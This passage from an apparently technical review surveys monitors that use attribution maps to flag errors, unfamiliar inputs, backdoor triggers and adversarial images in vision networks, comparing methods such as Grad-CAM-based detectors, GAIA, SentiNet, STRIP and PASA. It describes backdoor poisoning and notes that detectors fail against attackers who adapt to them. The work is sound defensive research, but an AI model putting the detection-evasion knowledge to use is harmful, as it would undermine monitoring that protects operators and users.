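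| MobileNet, broken | 15% ± 10 | 0.60 ± 0.31 | 0.44 ± 0.37 | 0.36 ± 0.18 |

Between 48 and 64% of the flagged photographs were errors, well above the error rate among all fault predictions, but the monitor missed more than half of the errors in every case.

Floreale and colleagues report accuracy gains of 6 to 10 percentage points, assuming that the reviewer corrects every flagged error and never changes a correct label. In the first row of the table, 100 predictions produce about 19 flags, of which nine are errors. A reviewer who corrected 80% of the flagged errors and wrongly changed 10% of the flagged correct labels would fix about seven predictions and introduce one error, for a gain of six points instead of nine.

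The results vary widely between folds because each Deep SAD model had few errors to learn from and few for setting its threshold. For MobileNet's flashover predictions, Floreale and colleagues trained each model from three random initializations, kept the best, and used leave-one-out validation to set the threshold with more data. Together, these changes reduced the standard deviation of F1 from 0.19 to 0.10.

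These steps make the monitor steadier, but Floreale and colleagues did not test what happens when the owner retrains the classifier. They trained each classifier once and built new Deep SAD models for each. Moving between architectures required more than a new threshold. MobileNet needed $\eta=100$ instead of 10, and one of the Deep SAD models for EfficientNet placed every map at the same point until they lowered its learning rate. The attribution method mattered too. With CartoonX instead, the monitor did about as well on MobileNet's "broken" predictions but failed on flashover, where the maps were too jittery.

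These tests compared Deep SAD only with a faithfulness score. To compute this score, the monitor repeatedly hides a random fifth of the picture, records how the output changes, and correlates those changes with the importance the map assigns to the hidden parts. A low correlation raises an alarm. Deep SAD had the higher F1 in all four cases, but for EfficientNet's flashover predictions it scored only 0.37 against 0.35. For MobileNet's flashover predictions, the faithfulness score flagged 92% of the photographs.

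The faithfulness score also requires 10,000 masked copies of each picture, which softmax confidence does not need. Floreale and colleagues did not test softmax confidence, so their results do not show whether the Grad-CAM maps catch any errors that softmax confidence would miss. The comparison would be simple, since both classifiers already produce the probabilities and the same threshold rule and folds could be reused.

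The computing time is short enough to be practical here. Training a Deep SAD model took five hours on one graphics processor. Checking a photograph took about 0.4 seconds on a laptop processor, so checking all 17,104 shells would take just under two hours.

### GAIA: scoring the gradients behind the map

*GAIA* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents a detector for images of classes that the network never learned. The detector uses the same gradients that Grad-CAM averages into weights, those of the class scores with respect to the cells of the feature maps. It needs no stored maps, so *GradPCA* (2025) groups it with methods that look for abnormal responses without modelling normal data.

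One version, GAIA-Z, counts zeros. It runs the image through the network, backpropagates the score of the predicted class to the chosen layers, and finds the share $\epsilon_k$ of cells in each feature map $k$ whose gradient is not zero. It then combines the shares into one anomaly score and flags the image if the score exceeds a threshold:

$$\Delta=\sqrt{\sum_k\epsilon_k^2}$$

In the Grad-CAM example at the start, all four gradients of $A^1$ and three of the four gradients of $A^2$ are non-zero, so the shares are 1 and 0.75 and the score is 1.25. If each map had only one non-zero gradient, the score would be 0.35. Chen and colleagues found far fewer zero gradients on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, especially in deep layers. They observed this difference but did not derive it from their proof, which shows that a feature whose gradient is zero everywhere has no importance for the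 output.

Exact zeros come mostly from inactive ReLUs. Networks with smooth activation functions, including most vision transformers, produce hardly any, so GAIA-Z has little to count. Replacing ReLUs with softplus functions makes maps steadier under input noise, but it would also remove the zeros.

GAIA-A, the other version, uses the average gradient of each feature map and draws on all class scores, not only the predicted one. For each feature map $A^k$ it calculates

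$$\epsilon_k=\frac{|g_k|}{\sqrt{|h|}}$$

where $g_k$ is the average gradient of the network's last feature layer with respect to $A^k$, and $h$ is the average gradient of the summed log-probabilities of all classes with respect to that last layer. It combines these values in the same way as GAIA-Z.

The denominator depends on the network's confidence. With $C$ classes, the gradient of the summed log-probabilities with respect to the score of class $j$ is $1-Cp_j$, where $p_j$ is the probability of that class. With 1,000 classes, this gradient is −899 for a class with probability 0.9, and 0 for every class if all are equally likely. An uncertain prediction therefore tends to make $h$ small and the anomaly score large.

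Chen and colleagues tested the two parts separately on a network trained on ImageNet. The AUROC was 0.84 with the output part $h$ alone, 0.85 with the inner part $g_k$ alone and 0.92 with both, compared with 0.79 for softmax confidence, so the inner gradients added information to the output. When GAIA-A used only the predicted class, the setting closest to an ordinary Grad-CAM map, its AUROC was 0.78, no better than softmax confidence.

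### GAIA against confidence and hidden activations

The main comparison used several sets of unfamiliar images for each network. The table shows the average share of unfamiliar images caught at a 5% false alarm rate, with the AUROC in brackets. The nearest-neighbour detector compares hidden activations with stored ones, and ASH modifies hidden activations before computing a score:

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
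|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 49% (0.89) | 17% (0.74) | 23% (0.79) |
| Energy | 60% (0.92) | 17% (0.74) | 29% (0.83) |
| Nearest neighbours | 67% (0.95) | 23% (0.76) | 46% (0.85) |
| ASH | 74% (0.94) | 19% (0.77) | 68% (0.93) |
| GAIA-Z | 97% (0.99) | 71% (0.95) | 47% (0.87) |
| GAIA-A | 87% (0.98) | 31% (0.86) | 63% (0.92) |

GAIA-Z did far better than the other methods on the two small-image benchmarks, but on ImageNet it did worse than both GAIA-A and ASH. Chen and colleagues point out that ASH needs careful tuning, while GAIA has no settings to adjust. The choice of layer still matters, since GAIA-Z's AUROC on ImageNet ranged from 0.50 with the first block of layers to 0.87 with the last.

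GAIA-Z can also do worse than softmax confidence when unfamiliar images resemble familiar ones. On a second CIFAR-100 network, its AUROC for TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs of objects, was 0.73, compared with 0.78 for softmax. Computing the score takes one forward and one backward pass, and the monitor can process images in batches.

Other detectors that use more than the class scores also have trouble with unfamiliar images that resemble the familiar ones. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) measures how a prediction changes when the network's weights vary slightly. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar set, the better of its two versions reached an AUROC of 0.86 on very different images, compared with 0.78 for softmax confidence. On similar images, the two versions reached 0.77 and 0.80, compared with 0.80 for softmax confidence.

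Unusual gradients don't always look the same, either. *Gradient Short-Circuit* (2025) reports that unfamiliar images had about 40% of their gradient in 50 coordinates, compared with 25% for familiar ones. This is compatible with the finding that unfamiliar images' gradients have fewer zeros, because a gradient can have few zeros and still be concentrated. For example, (9, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) has four fewer zeros than (4, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0), but its largest entry makes up 56% of the total rather than 25%. A monitor that only checked for diffuse gradients could miss images whose gradients are unusually concentrated.

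### GAIA on skin photographs

A larger test found much weaker results for GAIA-A. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, compared 40 detectors on networks that classify skin lesions as malignant or benign. They trained the networks on photographs without ink marks, rulers or colour charts, then tested whether the detectors flagged photographs with ink or charts. Most detectors did better when the mark had a colour similar to the lesion's. The table gives the AUROC:

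| Network and detector | Ink, similar colour | Ink, other colours | Chart, similar colour | Chart, other colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, GAIA-A | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| VGG16, softmax confidence | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| VGG16, nearest neighbours | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Vision transformer, GAIA-A | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Vision transformer, softmax confidence | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
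| Vision transformer, nearest neighbours | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

On a third architecture, ResNet18, GAIA-A caught 36 to 45% of the photographs with ink and 16 to 18% of those with charts at a false alarm rate of 20%. Softmax confidence caught 48% of those with ink and 25 to 27% of those with charts. Flagging photographs at random would have caught 20% of each.

GAIA-A therefore did worse than plain confidence on all three architectures. On the transformer, it usually scored the unfamiliar photographs as more normal than the familiar ones. Reversing the score would raise the AUROC to between 0.63 and 0.69, but an operator would have to know in advance to reverse it. Chen and colleagues had acknowledged that GAIA performs poorly on vision transformers. The number of classes may be another reason for the poor results, since GAIA-A was meant to gather evidence from many class scores and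 the skin classifiers have only two.

The nearest-neighbour detector's lead is probably overstated, because Anthony and colleagues chose its best setting for each kind of mark after seeing the results, from 210 settings on VGG16 and 695 on the transformer. GAIA-A and softmax confidence had one setting each, so the comparison between them is fair.

This study also provides evidence about how retraining affects the results, because each figure is an average over 25 networks trained with different seeds and data splits. The 95% confidence interval for GAIA-A was at most ±0.03 on VGG16 and ±0.06 on the transformer, so its poor results were not due to a single training run. However, AUROC does not measure whether a threshold set on one network gives the same false alarm rate on another.

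It is debatable whether a monitor should flag every photograph with ink on it. Ferreira and colleagues argue that developers should judge a monitor by the wrong predictions it catches, because an input's familiarity doesn't determine whether it is safe. Anthony and colleagues reply in effect that a prediction still deserves a flag when an artefact hides the evidence and the network gives the right label by coincidence. Under both standards, a monitor should flag images of unknown classes, but the standards differ on the inked photographs. Accuracy dropped by about 20 percentage points with purple ink and 9 with black, so many of the predictions were still correct. Chen and colleagues tested GAIA only on unfamiliar images, so whether it would catch errors on familiar ones remains open.

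### ThirdEye: monitoring a driving network

Softmax confidence is not available for every vision model. A network that steers a car returns an angle, not a list of class probabilities. ThirdEye, a monitor from 2022, uses heatmaps of the camera image, which its developers call attention maps, and turns each into a suspicion score. It can average the map's pixel values, measure how badly an autoencoder reconstructs the map, or use the map's derivative. (An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress typical inputs and restore them.)

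*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compared the best version of ThirdEye, which uses the derivative, with three other monitors. Two of the three researchers had helped develop ThirdEye. SelfOracle checks only the camera images, using an autoencoder. A deep ensemble is a set of steering networks trained from different random weights, and its score is the variance of their predicted angles. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network many times with random units switched off and also measures the variance.

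They used a driving simulator and networks trained in sunny weather. The test recordings contained 265 failures in which the car left the track. Some happened in darkness, rain, snow or fog, and others in sunshine with deliberately faulty networks, which the study calls mutants. For each monitor, the researchers fitted a curve to its scores in normal driving and set a threshold from it. A monitor succeeded if its highest score in a window of one second crossed the threshold one, two or three seconds before the failure. The table gives averages over all conditions, except for the last column. F3 combines precision and recall but gives recall more weight, because a missed failure is worse than a false alarm:

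| Monitor | Precision | Recall | F3 | F3 on faulty networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThirdEye | 24% | 88% | 66 | 84 |
| SelfOracle | 60% | 79% | 75 | 57 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 runs | 37% | 92% | 76 | 90 |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 78% | 94% | 90 | 93 |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 96% | 94% | 94 | 93 |

ThirdEye caught most failures, but three quarters of its alarms were false. It clearly outperformed SelfOracle on the faulty networks. Those tests used the same weather as training, so the camera images alone offered less evidence of failure, while the maps also reflected the network's behaviour. Maps can thus provide information that the input image lacks. The variance of an ensemble outperformed ThirdEye in every group of tests.

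The comparison with ensembles is imperfect. Grewal and colleagues had to train new networks for the ensembles, whereas ThirdEye used the original ones. The ensembles also scored existing recordings, so on the faulty networks they may have responded partly to unusual views of the road as the car drifted out of its lane.

The ensembles were also faster than ThirdEye and used less memory. On an ordinary processor, the ensemble of five took 2.5 milliseconds per image and the ensemble of 50 took 17.7. ThirdEye was 105 times slower than deep ensembles because it computes a heatmap for every frame. If that figure refers to the ensemble of five, ThirdEye took about a quarter of a second per image, during which a car at 30 miles per hour travels 3.5 metres. ThirdEye used 7.3 gigabytes of memory, compared with 1.4 for the ensemble of 50.

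Grewal and colleagues trained 138 networks and built 30 ensembles from them, so their ensemble results do not depend on a single training run. They did not repeat the ThirdEye test with retrained steering networks. Variation between seeds makes maps harder to compare, but an ensemble makes use of it. If networks trained with different seeds agree on the steering angle for familiar roads and disagree elsewhere, a monitor can use their disagreement as a warning.

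### Unusual reliance on image or text

Some classifiers take an image and a text together, such as a chest X-ray and a report. Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Modality Decides?*, present counterfactual modality attribution, which measures how much each contributed to a prediction. The method first searches for edited versions of the image and text that together change the predicted class. It then calculates the log-odds of the original class for four combinations. Let $v_{IT}$ be the value for the original pair, $v_I$ for the original image with the edited text, $v_T$ for the edited image with the original text, and $v_0$ for both edits. The contributions are

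$$\Phi_I=v_I-v_0,\qquad\Phi_T=v_T-v_0,\qquad\Phi_{IT}=v_{IT}-v_I-v_T+v_0$$

If the four values are $v_{IT}=3$, $v_I=2$, $v_T=-1.5$ and $v_0=-2$, the image contributes 4, the text 0.5 and their interaction 0.5, which add up to 5, the difference between the original pair and the edited one. The monitor compares this three-number profile with those of a reference set and flags the prediction if its profile lies unusually far from its 25th nearest neighbour. The profile contains no positions, so this method avoids the problem of comparing maps of different images.

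Hasić and colleagues tested this on digits paired with short text records and on X-ray studies, after planting shortcuts in both datasets. In the X-ray data, the shortcut was a hospital marker printed on the image in 6% of the studies, which indicated "abnormal". Text normally accounted for 72% of the total contribution, but when a prediction followed the marker, the image accounted for 78%. The AUROC for detecting such predictions was 0.987 on the digits and 1.000 on the X-rays. InterSHAP, an existing method that also separates the contributions of image, text and their interaction, reached 0.985 and 1.000, so the edits hardly improved detection and are mainly useful for showing where the shortcut is.

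The near-perfect scores come from an easy and very small test. Hasić and colleagues started with 15 inputs per group for the digits and 10 for the X-rays. Of the shortcut cases, they kept only those in which the classifier had followed the planted cue against contradictory evidence. They saw no false alarms at the main threshold, but zero out of ten is compatible with a true rate of up to 26%. The shortcuts were also rare, and Hasić and colleagues caution that a common one may look typical and escape detection.

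Generating the edits took 45 to 71 seconds per input on one graphics processor, so the method is better suited to offline audits than to live monitoring. The reported results are averaged over three runs of the attribution method, so they don't show how much the results would vary if the classifier were retrained. Hasić and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether unusual reliance reveals confident errors that an uncertainty score would miss.

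### Testing whether a map adds to confidence

A map can be less accurate than confidence and still be useful if it catches different errors. Suppose 100 of 1,000 predictions are wrong. At a false alarm rate of 5%, confidence catches 50 of the errors and the map catches 40. If all 40 are among the 50, the map catches no additional errors, but if only 10 are, the two signals together catch 80.

Flagging a prediction whenever either the map or the confidence score is unusual also raises the false alarm rate to as much as 10%, so the combination should be compared with confidence alone at 10%. If confidence alone catches 60 errors at that rate and the combination catches 80, the map adds 20. The evaluator should also include hidden activations in the test and repeat it on several retrained networks, resetting the threshold each time.

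The monitor has to compute a map for almost every image. Drawing maps only for low-confidence predictions would save time, but confidence already flags those. If maps add anything, it will be on confident predictions, which are usually the large majority.

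## Detecting backdoor triggers and adversarial images

A backdoor trigger or an adversarial patch should be among the easiest faults to find in an attribution map, because a small part of the image determines the output. (An adversarial patch is a pattern that fools even a network without a backdoor.) To work on any photograph, the pattern has to outweigh everything else in it. Suppose a network's score for "toaster" is 0 on a black image, 1 on a photograph of a dog, and 12 on the same photograph with a patch. With a black baseline, the attributions of Integrated Gradients add up to 1 without the patch and 12 with it. Most of the extra 11 usually falls on the patch.

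Jha et al. (2019), in *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples*, measured this concentration on ImageNet photographs by blacking out the pixels with the highest Integrated Gradients attributions. Removing the top 0.4% changed the predicted label on 98 to 99.7% of the images where a patch had fooled the model. One of the patches measured 50 by 50 pixels, about seven times the area removed.

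A monitor that flagged every image whose label changed under the same treatment would catch nearly all the patches but also flag 33% of clean images. Predictions on clean images can also depend on a few pixels, so a concentrated map is weak evidence of an attack.

### SentiNet: pasting the suspicious region elsewhere

*SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) added a test of how the highlighted region affects the classification of other pictures. Its monitor first draws the Grad-CAM map for the predicted class and keeps every pixel above 15% of the map's maximum. This region may cover part of the real object as well as the trigger. To separate them, the monitor cuts the picture into segments, runs the network on each, and selects the two classes with the highest confidence other than the predicted one. It then draws Grad-CAM maps for these two classes and forms further candidate regions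 by removing from the first region the areas it shares with the new maps.

Next, the monitor pastes each candidate region onto clean pictures (100 in most of the tests) and counts how many the network assigns to the suspicious class. A large region can cause errors just by hiding the object, so the monitor also pastes random noise of the same shape in the same place and records the network's average confidence.

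A trigger might change 95 of 100 predictions, with the network's confidence averaging 0.9 when noise replaces the trigger. A dog's head might change only five predictions, with the same confidence under noise. A region that covers most of the picture might change 60, but with a confidence of 0.3. Only the trigger combines many changed predictions with high confidence under noise. The monitor fits a curve along the upper edge of the results from clean pictures alone, then flags any picture whose result lies too far beyond it.

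Chou and colleagues tested SentiNet on three networks, counting only the attacks that had fooled the network:

| Attack | Task | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger planted by altering the weights | Face recognition | 99.2% | 0.3% |
| Backdoor from poisoned training data | Road signs | 85.0% | 13.1% |
| Adversarial patch | ImageNet | 98.5% | 4.8% |
| Two adversarial patches | ImageNet | 99.2% | 4.8% |
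| Printed patch, filmed | ImageNet | 93.7% | 9.8% |

The road-sign trigger was a yellow flower on a stop sign. Chou and colleagues attribute the weaker result on road signs to coarser Grad-CAM maps, which had 12 by 12 cells compared with 16 by 16 for the face network. A coarser region includes more of the surrounding sign, which makes triggered and clean pictures harder to tell apart.

The figures for the printed patch come from 541 video frames with the patch and 610 without it, all showing the same banana. Neighbouring frames look alike, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of separate photographs. A majority vote over ten frames classified the clean video correctly throughout and rejected the patched one.

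SentiNet gets most of its evidence from the pasting test. Grad-CAM highlights some region in every picture, and SentiNet never checks whether the map itself is unusual. It uses the map to choose which region to cut out and paste, so it doesn't have to test every part of the picture. SentiNet is also less dependent on stable maps, because the test can still work if noise or retraining shifts the highlighted region by a few pixels, as long as the region contains the trigger.

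*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) points out that SentiNet assumes the trigger is small, has recognisable edges and works on any picture. It also describes STRIP, a detector that uses no saliency map. STRIP blends the incoming picture with clean ones and flags it if the network's predictions remain unusually certain, because a trigger often survives the blending. On three datasets of small pictures, STRIP caught 96 to 100% of triggered images and passed 98 to 100% of normal ones. These figures show that a detector can do well without a saliency map, but not which method is better, because SentiNet was tested on different datasets.

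A map has a clearer advantage when the operator wants to repair the image. Februus, another system in the survey by Guo and colleagues, uses Grad-CAM to find the trigger, cuts it out and fills the gap with a generative network. This reduced the attacks' success rate to about zero.

SentiNet is slow for a live camera. In the version that Chou and colleagues ran, segmentation took 2 seconds per picture, Grad-CAM 0.4 and the pasting test 2.5. They expected better software to cut the pasting test to 0.1 seconds, which would still leave a total of 2.5 seconds per picture.

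### How accurately maps locate a trigger

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested how well 16 attribution methods highlight a planted trigger. They trained two networks to respond to small pictures pasted onto photographs. A smiley face, for example, made one network classify the image as "bullfrog" 96% of the time. Each trigger was 64 by 64 pixels on a 224 by 224 image, with random colour changes, added noise and blurred edges. For 100 triggered images, they calculated the correlation between each attribution map and a mask that was 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere. They did the same for an edge detector, which uses no information from the network.

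Only occlusion, which slides a blank square over the image and records how the output changes, consistently beat the edge detector. Plain saliency and four methods that alter the input did modestly better than the edge detector on average, but the other ten, including Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, did not. Casper and colleagues conclude that attribution methods often highlight triggers poorly, even when the user already has an image containing one.

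The correlation is a strict measure because it is lower when a map marks only part of the trigger. A map that evenly highlighted one quarter of the trigger and nothing else would score only 0.48, even though a person could still use it to find the trigger.

Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, used a different measure on 36 backdoored networks. They drew a box around the salient part of each map and divided the area it shared with the trigger by the total area the two covered. They then restored the original pixels inside the box and checked whether the correct label came back. The table gives the overlap, with the share of labels restored in brackets, for grey squares at random positions. LIME hides random groups of pixels and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs:

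| Network | Trigger width | Plain gradients | Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 20 pixels | 0.53 (92%) | 0.23 (51%) | 0.36 (93%) |
| VGG-16 | 60 pixels | 0.47 (84%) | 0.23 (22%) | 0.42 (68%) |
| ResNet-50 | 20 pixels | 0.27 (45%) | 0.17 (97%) | 0.31 (98%) |
| ResNet-50 | 60 pixels | 0.49 (71%) | 0.40 (47%) | 0.43 (69%) |
| AlexNet | 20 pixels | 0.57 (88%) | 0.02 (44%) | 0.39 (91%) |
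| AlexNet | 60 pixels | 0.74 (98%) | 0.15 (40%) | 0.42 (64%) |

Overlap can be low because Grad-CAM's box is much larger than the trigger or because the box covers only a small part of it. On ResNet-50, the overlap with the small trigger was only 0.17, yet restoring the area inside the box brought back 97% of the labels. A box of 48 by 48 pixels around a trigger of 20 by 20 would give this overlap and cover the whole trigger. On VGG-16, the overlap with the large trigger was slightly higher (0.23), but only 22% of the labels returned. A box of 29 by 29 pixels inside a trigger of 60 by 60 would give this overlap and leave about three quarters of the trigger in place. Lin and colleagues confirm that Grad-CAM tended to cover the entire trigger on ResNet-50 but only a small part of it on the other two networks.

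A box that is somewhat too large harms SentiNet less than one that cuts off most of the trigger, so the overlap score alone would be a poor guide for choosing its saliency map.

The two studies also disagree about occlusion. In the tests by Lin and colleagues, its overlap with the 60-pixel trigger was 0.53 to 0.54 when the trigger was always in the corner, but 0.10 to 0.23 when it was placed at random. They attribute the drop to the blank square moving in fixed steps, which may not line up with the trigger. Casper and colleagues also placed their triggers at random and still found occlusion the best method, so the square's size, its step and how the map is scored probably matter a great deal.

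Every image in these two studies contained a trigger, so they measured how well the maps located triggers, not whether the maps could distinguish triggered images from clean ones. A detector can still work when the map locates the trigger poorly, as long as the map differs enough from normal maps. Grad-CAM did this in Denain and Steinhardt's audit, where it singled out triggered images for all six backdoored models with the help of reference models.

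### ML-LOO: the spread of attribution scores

Most adversarial images have no trigger to cut out, because the attacker changes pixels all over the picture by small amounts. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ML-LOO*, look instead at how widely the attribution scores are spread. They compute the scores by leaving out one pixel value at a time. If $p_c(x)$ is the probability of the predicted class and $x_{(i)}$ is the image with value $i$ set to zero, the attribution is

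$$\phi_i=p_c(x)-p_c(x_{(i)})$$

The anomaly score is the interquartile range of the attributions, the distance between the values that cut off their lowest and highest quarters. If a quarter of the attributions lie below −0.001 and a quarter lie above 0.002, the score is 0.003. Yang and colleagues found larger ranges for adversarial images and suggest that attacks push images into unstable areas, where many single pixels can affect the prediction. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so one map requires 3,072 altered copies of the image.

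This simple version fails on adversarial images that the network classifies with high confidence. Yang and colleagues therefore also measured how leaving out each value affects neurons in the middle layers, which showed signs of uncertainty even when the output was confident. A logistic regression combines the spreads from these neurons.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and report better detection than earlier methods based on hidden activations. However, they trained the regression on 1,000 adversarial images and the matching normal ones. An operator may not have examples of the attack they need to detect, although Yang and colleagues found that the detector could transfer between kinds of attack.

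Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues (2024), in *PASA*, retested the simple version with a threshold set using only normal images. Its average AUROC was 0.90 on handwritten digits, but 0.51 and 0.61 on two CIFAR-10 networks. These results are stronger evidence against the idea than against the full method, because the retest omitted the middle layers and used Integrated Gradients, which Yang and colleagues had found less effective than leaving out pixels.

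On ImageNet, the AUROC for one attack was 0.11 on one network and 0.15 on another. The adversarial images therefore usually had a smaller spread than the normal ones, whereas the detector flags images with a larger spread.

### PASA: adding noise and measuring the change

PASA, the detector that Bhusal and colleagues propose, adds random noise $\eta$ to the image and measures how far the class scores and the Integrated Gradients map move:

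$$\delta_1=\sum_c\left|S_c(x+\eta)-S_c(x)\right|,\qquad\delta_2=\sum_i\left|\mathrm{IG}_i(x+\eta)-\mathrm{IG}_i(x)\right|$$

PASA compares each of its two numbers with a threshold derived from 5,000 normal images. The paper describes the final decision inconsistently. In one place, PASA flags an image if either number fails its threshold, and in another only if both do. The first rule would catch more attacks but also flag more normal images.

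On handwritten digits, noise changed the scores and maps of adversarial images more than those of normal ones. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, adversarial images showed the smaller change, so a detector for those datasets should flag images whose scores and maps change less. For example, noise might change a normal image's scores from (6, 1, 0) to (3, 2, 1), a total change of 5, and an adversarial image's from (1, 12, 0) to (1.5, 11, 0.5), a total change of 2.

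Bhusal and colleagues suggest that normal images in complex datasets lie near decision boundaries, whereas adversarial images lie in areas unlike the training data, where noise has little effect on the output. A sharp change in the gradient is therefore not a reliable sign of an attack, because it can also occur with a normal image and alter its saliency map. The operator has to know whether large or small changes are suspicious for the dataset.

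The amount of noise also varies by dataset, with a standard deviation of 0.5% of the value range for digits, 15% for CIFAR and 35% for ImageNet. Bhusal and colleagues call PASA unsupervised, but they chose these levels by testing detection on adversarial images. An operator without such images would have to guess the level.

They tested several attacks that limit the change to each pixel value, at strengths from 8 to 64 on the 0–255 scale. The table gives the average AUROC. The second column is the retest of the simple spread score, the third checks how noise changes the class probabilities, and MagNet measures how badly a denoising network reconstructs the image:

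| Dataset and network | Spread of attributions | Noise, probabilities only | MagNet | PASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| ImageNet, MobileNet | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.87 |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.79 |

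PASA's lead is largest on ImageNet, but the averages include strong attacks that change pixels by up to a quarter of their range, and people could often see these changes. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, PASA's AUROC was 0.75 to 0.87 for three common attacks at their weakest setting. With thresholds set for 5% false alarms, it caught only 11 to 25% of the images altered by these weaker attacks.

Some attacks were hard to detect at any strength. On handwritten digits, the AUROC was between 0.55 and 0.62 for one iterative attack and 0.58 for another that searches for a minimal change. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, it was 0.59 for an attack that limits the overall size of the change rather than the change to each pixel. Bhusal and colleagues also say that PASA does not work directly on patches, which SentiNet was built to detect.

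The map's contribution varied by network. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, the change in the map alone worked almost as well as the full detector. On the VGG network, the change in class scores was the better signal. On ImageNet, combining the two worked clearly better than either alone.

A calculation by Bhusal and colleagues helps explain why the two signals often overlap. In a network with one layer and a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives pixel $i$ a fixed share of the rise in the score:

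$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=\frac{w_ix_i}{\sum_jw_jx_j}\,\big[S(x)-S(0)\big]$$

If noise leaves these shares nearly unchanged, the map changes only when the score does and adds no information. In a deep network, the shares can change independently of the score, so the map may contain information that the scores don't.

### Comparing predictions with trusted images

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, released in April 2026, attributes a network's prediction on a new image to a small set of trusted images instead of to pixels. The trusted images do not have to come from the training set, but the operator must be confident that the network handles them normally. The method makes many slightly altered copies of the network's weights. It then records each copy's loss on the new image, using the network's own predicted label, and on each trusted image.

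If the same parts of the network handle two images, their losses should rise and fall together across altered copies of the network. Suppose four altered copies have losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.3 on a trusted picture of an aeroplane. If their losses on another normal aeroplane picture are 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.6, the correlation between the two sets is 1. A picture that the network calls an aeroplane because of a trigger might have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3, which have a correlation of 0 with those of the trusted picture. One version of the detector averages the correlations within each class and flags the image if even the highest average is low.

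The study tested the method on BackdoorBench, a collection of backdoored image classifiers, with seven kinds of attack and four datasets. It rated each defence by

$$\mathrm{DER}=\frac{1+\max(0,\Delta_{\text{attack}})-\max(0,\Delta_{\text{accuracy}})}{2}$$

where $\Delta_{\text{attack}}$ is the fall in the attack's success rate and $\Delta_{\text{accuracy}}$ is the fall in accuracy on clean images. Doing nothing scores 0.5. A defence that cuts the success rate from 100% to 5% and costs five percentage points of accuracy scores 0.95.

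With 5% of the training images poisoned, the best version that judges images one at a time had an average rating of 0.93, and the next best method, STRIP, had 0.83. For both, the study chose the threshold that gave the highest rating, which an operator could not do without examples of the attack. The ratings are therefore higher than an operator should expect, but the comparison between the two methods is fair in this respect.

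With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the best score was 0.63, compared with 0.59 for the strongest alternative. Part of this drop may come from weaker backdoors, because if an undefended attack succeeds only 20% of the time, even a perfect defence scores 0.60.

This method does not need the trigger to occupy one region. On CIFAR-10, it scored 0.95 against Blended, an attack that mixes a pattern into the whole picture, so SentiNet has no distinct region to cut out. But it cannot show where a trigger is, and it needs more computation than detectors based on hidden activations. The study suggests running a faster monitor first and using this method to confirm its alarms. It did not test a detector based on attribution maps, so it does not show how Grad-CAM would have compared on the same models.

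### What a result against a fixed attack shows

Most of these experiments fixed the attack before running the detector. A high detection rate therefore shows only that this kind of attack leaves a measurable trace in the network tested, and the trace may not appear with a different attack or network. SentiNet detected 99% of triggered images on the face network but 85% on the road-sign network, and PASA's AUROC on the CIFAR-10 ResNet ranged from 0.59 to 0.98 depending on the attack.

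Detectors of this kind have failed against attackers who knew about them, and PASA's AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.69 in such a test. The published detection rates are therefore not guaranteed to hold against deliberate attacks, and the absence of alarms does not prove that no attack took place.

Tests against fixed attacks are more informative when nobody is adapting to the detector. For example, a factory might want to catch a known trigger that someone reuses, or a harmless sticker that happens to mislead the network. Even then, if such pictures are rare, most of SentiNet's alarms would be false, given its 4.8% false alarm rate on ImageNet photographs.
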